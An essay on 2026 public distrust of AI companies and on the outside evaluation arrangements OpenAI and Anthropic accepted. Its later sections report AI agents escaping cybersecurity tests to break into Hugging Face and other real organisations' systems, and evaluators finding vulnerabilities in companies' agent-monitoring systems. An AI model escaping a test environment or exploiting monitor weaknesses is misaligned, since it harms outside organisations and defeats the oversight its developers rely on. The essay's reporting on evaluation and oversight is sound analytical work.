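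The Pew Research Center has the longest record. It asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then barely moved. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park 2026) reports that it was 52 percent again in June 2026. The latest survey sampled 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center 2026). Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026.

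Polls from October 2026 gave mixed results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken on 9–13 October, found that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society and 42 percent thought it was good. The same respondents were evenly divided over whether AI was good or bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that opinion had improved, with 46 percent viewing AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably in its survey of 1–5 October, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier.

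Most of these poll questions are about the technology, and a person can like a chatbot while distrusting the company that makes it. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reports that three in five people in Britain had an unfavourable view of AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, so a respondent may have been thinking of an employer's hiring software.

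### Customers who left and customers who stayed

Some of OpenAI's customers acted on their distrust at the end of February 2026. Its rival Anthropic had refused to lift safeguards that stopped the US military from using Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

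The next day, US uninstalls of OpenAI's ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from Friday's rate, according to Sensor Tower data cited in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that new US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 percent on Saturday and a further 5 percent on Sunday, leaving them about 17 percent below Friday's level. Downloads of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose by 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days.

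The boycott was probably smaller than these percentages suggest. Few people uninstall a popular app on an ordinary day, so four times the usual number can be a tiny share of its users. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* says ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide.

The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, claimed by June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). That is about 0.3 percent of the daily mobile users. Suppose that every one of them had been paying $20 a month, an assumed price, and kept the promise for a year. OpenAI would have lost

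700,000 × $20 × 12 = $168 million.

Even if OpenAI lost every customer who pledged to leave over its Pentagon contract, the contract could bring in slightly more than the lost revenue, though perhaps over several years. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the campaign counted the pledges itself and some of the people who signed were probably using the free version.

The QuitGPT boycott was a response to political donations and the military contract, not to a safety failure. Everything-PR reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes a youth-led campaign driven by concern about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions.

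A British poll from September 2026 has more to do with safety. Almost one in four people told the pollster Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had only cut back. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third had stopped or cut back. If these answers are accurate, fear about safety has reduced demand far more than QuitGPT did. But people often misjudge their own habits, and someone who has just read a frightening headline may exaggerate how much less they use AI.

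Other evidence suggests that use is holding up. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons still used AI every week in October. In the United States, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. That figure counts anyone who has ever tried one, so it could rise even if regular users were leaving. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) offers a better test because the polling company Morning Consult surveys consumers continuously. Trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then declined, while reported use kept rising.

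Heavy users can be distrustful too. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that studies public attitudes to companies, surveyed 1,000 American adults in August and found that people who used AI every day were the strongest supporters of pausing its development. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that only 27 percent of the youngest British adults would keep generative AI if they could get rid of it, although other studies suggest that this age group is among its most active users.

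Rising use is therefore poor evidence that the public accepts what AI companies do. Someone may need a chatbot to keep up at work and still vote for a candidate who promises to restrain the company that makes it. In the pulp mill study's terms, such a company would be losing its social license even as it gained customers.

### Whether one company's failure hurts the others

AI companies have a poor reputation as a group. Laughlin reports that AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 product and industry categories, after an adjustment for how well people knew the brands. Sixty percent of AI brands were in the most distrusted quarter of the more than 3,000 brands that Morning Consult tracks.

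Many people also know little about individual companies. In a January 2026 poll of about 1,800 people for the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026), 44 percent had no opinion of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared with 18 percent for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. People who know nothing about a company's leader may well judge the company by its industry, as Canadians who lived far from Dow's plants did.

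But companies can all be unpopular without one company's failure making the others less popular. To detect such a spillover, researchers would have to measure opinion of each company before and after an incident at one of them. The Reuters/Ipsos poll can't detect it because it asked about AI companies as a group. The best available case is the February boycott, when people angry with OpenAI moved to its closest rival.

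Three months later, people still saw the two companies differently. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in an annual reputation survey of the 100 most visible companies in America. OpenAI's score differed by 12 points between Republicans and Democrats, and Anthropic's by one. In Britain, YouGov found in June that ChatGPT outscored the average AI brand on almost every measure of reputation, despite OpenAI's controversies. A company can therefore improve its standing with the public, which is a reason to invite an assessor before its rivals do.

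The February dispute may have been unusually easy for outsiders to judge, because one company had publicly refused the military's terms and the other had signed a contract. By contrast, few customers could compare two companies' methods for keeping AI agents inside a test environment. Nobody was hurt in the dispute that led to the boycott, either. If AI follows the pattern that Brown, Corbet and colleagues found in chemical accidents, rivals would gain customers after a scandal like February's, but after a deadly accident they would lose trust along with the company responsible.

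An essay in IPS Journal, a political magazine, gives the nuclear industry as an example of such a spillover. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, public opposition led Germany to close all its nuclear plants. But many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, so the accident may have done more to settle that long dispute than to create new distrust.

### Investors, insurers and staff

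IPS Journal argues that distrust threatens the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both still spend more cash than they take in, and investors value them at close to $1 trillion. To justify those valuations, they will have to win more users, sell to more businesses and government agencies, and get permits for data centres. The argument is reasonable, but it gives no evidence that investors have reduced what they will pay.

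Economists used daily share prices to measure the cost to companies after the Bhopal disaster, but they could not do this for OpenAI in February 2026 because its shares did not trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI was still preparing to list them in June. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so a fall in their share prices would be hard to attribute to distrust of AI.

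A stock-market listing would make OpenAI's investors easier to study. Companies that sell shares to the American public have to describe the main risks to their business, and a bad reputation could be one of them. Disclosing that risk would be weak evidence of an actual cost, since lawyers also list risks that may never materialise. It would be more convincing if the share price fell after a scandal or a lender demanded a higher interest rate.

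Insurers have less reason than investors to care about popularity, because they lose money when a client has to pay for harm, whether or not the public likes the client. IPS Journal notes that bereaved parents are suing technology companies over products they say contributed to their children's deaths. Distrust could make such cases more expensive if it led more families to sue or made juries less sympathetic to the companies, but the claims would exist even if the industry were popular.

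Insurance could still give AI companies a reason to accept verification, as it does for nuclear operators. An insurer that trusted an outside assessor's findings could charge a careful company less. The company would then benefit from the inspection even if the public never saw the results.

A bad image can also make it harder to recruit staff, which Gunningham listed among the chemical industry's problems. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 percent. One resignation does not show that AI companies are short of staff. Both men also worked on the technology, so they did not need opinion polls to know about the danger.

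In these cases, staff influenced the public. LBC named Hubinger's warning as one source of British concern about AI. Employees can reveal things a company would prefer to keep private, and people may take these warnings seriously because the employees have something to lose by speaking. A company might therefore want outside checks to reassure its researchers, who could understand a technical report better than most customers. But its staff would also quickly notice if the assessor had seen too little.

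Distrust among young people could also make it harder for AI companies to recruit. Most Americans under 30 are now more concerned than excited about AI, and the companies will have to hire from that generation. But the few thousand people with the right skills may think differently from their peers, and high pay may outweigh their doubts.

### Neighbours and legislators

In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 66 percent of Americans opposed building new data centres in the United States, and 72 percent opposed a new one in their own community. Opposition to a local data centre was highest in rural areas, at 78 percent. Majorities of both Democrats (81 percent) and Republicans (58 percent) opposed one.

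Public opposition to construction costs a company money when officials act on it by refusing a permit, delaying a connection to the electricity grid or making the company pay more for power. Opposition in a poll doesn't stop construction by itself. Companies can build in another town instead, but that becomes harder as more towns object.

The opposition seems to be reaching politicians. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report that draws on the Washington Post, says that AI and data centres became important issues in the 2026 races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Less than two weeks before the election, some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the Trump administration's support for data centres, so they must have thought the issue could lose them votes. It is less clear how they would act in office, because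 a new data centre also brings investment.

The public also wants more control over the companies. Two-thirds of Americans in the October poll thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 54 percent of Republicans. In LBC's British poll, 69 percent wanted more regulation and 6 percent wanted less. Yet according to the Straits Times report, the federal government had done little by late September, when the House of Representatives was in recess until November and the president favoured fast development.

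The response may be slow partly because voters don't know whom to reward. In the October poll, 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI. Voters may also care more about other problems, in which case politicians can safely ignore what the majority thinks about AI. In June 2026, when Britain's official statistics agency asked adults about the important issues facing the country, 88 percent named the cost of living and 78 percent named the health service (ONS, 2026).

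Some people in the industry evidently take the threat of regulation seriously. Everything-PR reports that Brockman gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports deregulating AI. Through such spending, public distrust may cost AI companies and their leaders money even if no new law passes. The spending can also add to the distrust, as Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. did when QuitGPT made it an issue.

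An industry-run programme like the early Responsible Care would start with little public support. When Just Capital asked who should oversee AI, 18 percent of American adults chose an industry coalition and 11 percent chose an association of industry leaders supervised by Congress. Among daily users, the shares were 29 and 18 percent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most people wanted federal officials to have a major role in setting safety standards.

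### Complaints that an inspector could answer

People distrust AI companies for many reasons, and checks on models would address only some of them. The October poll asked Americans how much risk they saw in several possible effects of AI. The table shows the results, along with a judgement about whether an outside assessor who tested a company's models and safeguards could help address each fear.

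| Fear | Americans who see a high risk | Could checks on models help? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks into secure computer systems | 73% | Yes, by testing what models can do and whether safeguards hold |
| AI eliminates many jobs | 65% | No |
| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% | Very little |
| AI increases economic inequality | 54% | No |
| AI causes human extinction | 33% | Perhaps, if tests can find dangerous abilities or behaviour in time |

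Worry about jobs is widespread and growing. McClain and Park report that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Gallup found that 79 percent expected fewer jobs over the next ten years. Verification could make this worry worse, because an assessor who confirms that a model is safe and reliable gives employers another reason to replace workers with it.

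Objections to data centres are also mostly about things other than what AI models can do. The Straits Times report mentions neighbours angry about noise, and electricity and water are other common complaints. In summer 2026, OpenAI invited online influencers to a camp in New York state to promote one of its products. According to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and 'selling out'*, critics attacked the influencers for helping a company that they said harmed the environment, and one influencer deleted her post. An auditor could check a data centre's water use, but that would be a different inspection from one that tests whether a model can write a computer virus. A company that wants a permit would do better to offer its neighbours a quieter building or pay for new power lines than to have its models inspected.

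In Britain, 81 percent of adults told the Office for National Statistics that AI made it difficult to tell whether news was fake, 77 percent that it used personal data without consent, and 63 percent that it increased the chance of cybercrime. An auditor could examine how a company collects data, and testing a model could make it less useful to criminals. Neither would do much about fake news that people make with models already in circulation.

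The February boycott raised another question, whether a company should let the military use its models for surveillance and weapons. An assessor could in principle check whether a company kept its promises about military use, but on a classified network the government would decide what the assessor saw. Many of the people who left ChatGPT also objected to the contract itself, which such a check would not address.

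Verification might still answer the complaint of the 73 percent who worried that companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm. An independent assessor could tell them whether a company's safeguards work, but it is less clear whether they would believe the assessor. An IPS Journal article argues that most people can't judge technical evidence and rely instead on their confidence in the institutions behind it. It cites genetically modified food, which 88 percent of surveyed scientists considered safe. The share of Americans who agreed fell to 37 percent by 2014 and 27 percent by 2020.

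The example suggests that a good report may not restore trust, though it concerns general scientific opinion rather than an inspector who has visited a particular company. The Exxon tour that reassured a city manager suggests that people may respond better to what they can see for themselves. But most people will never tour an AI laboratory, and they would learn little about the models if they did.

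Trust in the inspector would matter most if the government did the checking. IPS Journal reports that only 39 percent of Americans said in 2026 that they trusted the government to do what is right. An AI company seeking public confidence might therefore prefer an independent organisation, though many people would doubt one that the company had chosen and paid.

### Chemical companies then and AI companies now

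People could seldom boycott a chemical company in the 1980s, so they pressured it through officials and neighbours. AI companies sell directly to the public, so their customers can leave within minutes, but the boycott of 2026 appears to have done OpenAI little harm. Like chemical companies, AI companies seem to face more danger from permit decisions and new laws than from boycotts. Accepting verification might help a company with legislators who worry about safety, but it would do little to satisfy neighbours who object to noise or the price of electricity.

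| Channel | Chemical companies in the 1980s | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Mostly other manufacturers, so the public had little chance to boycott | A brief surge in ChatGPT uninstalls; reported use of AI still rising in the spring |
| Investors | Shares of uninvolved companies fell 1 to 2 percent in the week after Bhopal, then recovered within a month | High valuations; no public share price for OpenAI at the time of the boycott |
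| Liability and insurance | Union Carbide paid $470 million over Bhopal | Lawsuits by bereaved parents, which depend on alleged harm more than on public opinion |
| Permits | Trouble finding communities that would accept new plants | 72 percent oppose a data centre in their community, and candidates have taken up the issue |
| Staff | Trouble recruiting managers and scientists | A public resignation over extinction risk, but not in response to public opinion |
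| Legislators | A federal right-to-know law within two years of Bhopal | Majorities for more regulation, but little federal action by late September |
| Rivals | Accidents at one company hurt others more after Bhopal | Claude gained users when ChatGPT lost them; a deadly accident might have the opposite effect |

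## What did the AI incidents of 2026 lead companies to accept?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models under test had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. By mid-November both had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. They and four other companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising independent checks. The companies still choose their evaluators and can let the agreements lapse, so these checks belong to the contract step of outside control. But the new evaluators can generally see more than earlier ones, and some can publish without the company's approval.

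### Reviews by invitation

OpenAI and Anthropic had both let outsiders test their systems before the incidents. By September 2025 OpenAI had voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic let the same two bodies test its systems at various stages of development.

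OpenAI was already citing public trust as a reason for external testing eight months before its agents broke into another company. In November 2025, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that outsiders could confirm the company's safety claims and find its blind spots, and that OpenAI also hoped to "foster trust" in its safeguards.

Some of the most critical assessments came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models that provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing. METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks in March attacking some of the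 systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

Companies and evaluators negotiated such reviews case by case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) had proposed a more regular system with common levels of assurance, but companies were free to ignore it.

A month later, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in February 2026 in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden while its competitors share the benefit, like the lone volunteer in the hypothetical example of five firms.

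### From the Hugging Face breach to the pledges

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed cybersecurity test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and their campaign involved four accounts at outside services.

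That summer Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. OpenAI disclosed another case, in which a model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Irregular, the outside firm involved in that test, later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario, which shows that outside testers can cause incidents as well as find them.

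OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

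In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. The exercise began in the same month as the breach, so OpenAI may have been planning it beforehand.

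On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to admit evaluators with similar access.

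On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

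### The White House accord

Later in September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the company behind xAI's models) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

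The accord is voluntary, and NPR read it as a sign that the government would not regulate the companies for now. The companies had no common rules for evaluators, so a signatory could meet the promise with either a deep or a shallow investigation. In this respect the accord resembles the first version of Responsible Care, whose members promised good-faith efforts but mostly decided for themselves what was enough.

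### The argument over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The talks also covered having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

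Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have softened by 8 October, several days before Reuters published its story. The story itself can't have caused the change, though Anthropic may have known that reporters were asking questions.

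On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing what happens inside models.

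### What evaluators may see and publish

The table compares two of OpenAI's new agreements with its summer pilot and with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, announced October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced November | Transluce at OpenAI, starting December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two | Six | Six | Number not announced |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | About the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training records and approved staff, for agreed questions | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of earlier runs |
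| Publication | A broad summary | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices, with no veto | Two reports; claims from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Its own report, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose it | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can report whether this affected its conclusions |

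Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous of the four. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks. Anthropic withholds the design of its models because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share such details if there is a strong reason and internal approval. METR has separated the team from the rest of its staff, so METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team learns.

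Anthropic gives other evaluators much less access than METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

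Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so it could act on a finding that the public never sees, much as utility executives act on the confidential ratings of nuclear plants.

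METR will carry out two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, METR will look for bad behaviour by a model during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can choose what to look for within limits OpenAI has agreed to. The second will test whether OpenAI's monitoring systems detect such behaviour. The two organisations were still discussing the scope of this second assessment when OpenAI made its announcement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

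Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire also plans to publish some.

The evaluators' funding also varies. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and depends on donations and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better.

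Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may lose its safety contract, and if it also sells the AI company's products to its own clients, it could lose much more income.

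The agreements at OpenAI are short. Apollo's team will stay for four months and Transluce's for six weeks. Transluce does not state in its published terms who can end the pilot early, but OpenAI would hardly need that right, because it could decline to renew.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or remove its examiners because the law gives them access, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

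### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce, one of the four organisations OpenAI chose, says its own access is not comparable. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its first assessment by METR would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

The limits on talking to staff drew the most criticism. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

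That rule could stop the people with the most useful information from coming forward. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a safety problem would have to let the company know about the conversation before describing the problem. The publication rule adds to the difficulty, because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence.

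OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can use a set procedure to get an official statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most important for judging the company's safety claims.

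Ahmad may be right about the tools, but access to selected tools is narrower than an employee's access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for acting when nobody was forcing it, but concludes that the company has not met Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The agreements satisfy the accord because its promise was vaguer than Altman's.

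OpenAI could still honour the pledge. The company and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other developers that signed the accord have attracted less attention. Google and Meta had some experience of outside review. They, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the published report, according to a repost of METR's announcement.

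In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that companies still did much of their safety testing internally. Google DeepMind was using automated tests and specialist teams that try to make its Gemini models misbehave. Elon Musk, whose company makes xAI's models, had supported Amodei's proposal in September. But only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have announced embedded evaluators by late November.

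### Why the two companies agreed

The incidents clearly influenced the timing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their models only weeks before their chief executives made their pledges. Outside access also grew afterwards. In March, Anthropic had let one METR researcher test some of its monitoring systems for three weeks, and in October it gave six people access across much of the company.

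It is less clear how the incidents had this effect. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found almost no change in opinion of AI between August and September, so the companies were probably not responding to a sudden loss of public support. They may have feared that a worse incident would cause one. They may also have worried about officials, investors or their own staff, or recognised that they did not understand their models well enough.

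Anthropic's stated reason is accountability. It says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine that information and share their reasoned conclusions. This is close to the argument that a careful company needs verification because outsiders can't see inside it. OpenAI said that public reports by independent assessors would give people a clearer view of how companies manage risk. Both statements are consistent with a concern for reputation, but companies would also say the same if they were mainly trying to avoid regulation.

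Legal pressure was growing too. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had opened an inquiry into the whole industry. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its four assessors. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

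ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI had said only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord, which it was free not to sign. Transluce dated its announcement 13 November, the Friday before OpenAI's, so the lawsuit probably did not prompt that agreement, though OpenAI may have expected legal trouble. The accord cannot explain the chief executives' pledges either, because they came before it. But the companies may have hoped that voluntary checks would prevent stricter rules, as the Canadian chemical producers hoped when they adopted their principles.

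Plans to sell shares could have made companies either more or less willing to accept outside evaluation. Reuters reports that AI companies are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars in what could be major stock-market listings. An outside assessor could reassure investors who fear another breach, but its report could also alarm them or reveal a technical advantage they are paying for. A company preparing a listing therefore has reason to invite an evaluator and to control what the evaluator publishes. According to Reuters' sources, both companies behaved this way in early October.

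Staff may have added to the pressure. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of AI in the same month as Amodei's essay. That timing is as consistent with the other explanations as it is with staff pressure.

Rivalry explains Altman's promise better than any of these. Once Anthropic had offered evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI would have looked as if it had something to hide if it refused. Altman responded the same day, before either company had worked out the terms, which suggests that he was answering a competitor rather than announcing a finished plan.

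Earlier beliefs must also have mattered, because both companies had worked with outside evaluators before the summer. They may have mattered a great deal for Anthropic, which accepted more than OpenAI did. If the seriousness of a scandal determined how much a company accepted, OpenAI would probably have gone further, since its breach of Hugging Face drew a lot of attention and led to an outside investigation. Anthropic may have believed more strongly in outside checks, or it may have seen a chance to look better than its main rival.

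A comparison with the rest of the industry can't show why two companies went furthest. Both had suffered embarrassing incidents, worked with METR before and made public pledges. They also had possible share sales ahead of them, whereas Google and Meta were already publicly traded. Any of these differences could explain why Google and Meta did less. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is a weaker explanation, because it covered the whole industry.

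### Image repair or real scrutiny

Critics can make a good case that the companies mainly want to look better. Each company chose its own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those may be the most capable and the least tested. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the magazine criticises appear in the evaluators' own announcements.

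Weak terms also make verification less useful as a signal. If a company can call its evaluators "embedded" while limiting them to selected models and approved staff, it can claim much of the same credit while accepting less scrutiny. People who read only the headlines would then think OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted the same terms.

The evaluators have partly guarded against this by insisting on the right to describe their own limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Even if most customers never read these disclosures, a regulator or a journalist can use them to tell a deep assessment from a shallow one.

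METR's history is better evidence that some of the scrutiny is real. In May, METR publicly judged that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator and gave up any veto over METR's findings. A company that wanted only praise would have chosen a less critical evaluator. To a lesser extent, this is also true of OpenAI, which signed new agreements with METR after METR and Redwood had found gaps in its monitoring system.

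These two explanations are compatible. Anthropic may have chosen a tough critic because METR's approval would help its reputation more than approval from a firm it pays. If so, concern for its reputation led to better scrutiny. The chemical industry took almost 17 years to move from a binding code to compulsory outside audits, while Anthropic admitted METR's team about three months after the Hugging Face breach. But no AI company has to admit outside reviewers, whereas the chemical association eventually required audits of all its members.

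Even an honest evaluator with broad access can miss things. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. They would have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own tests.

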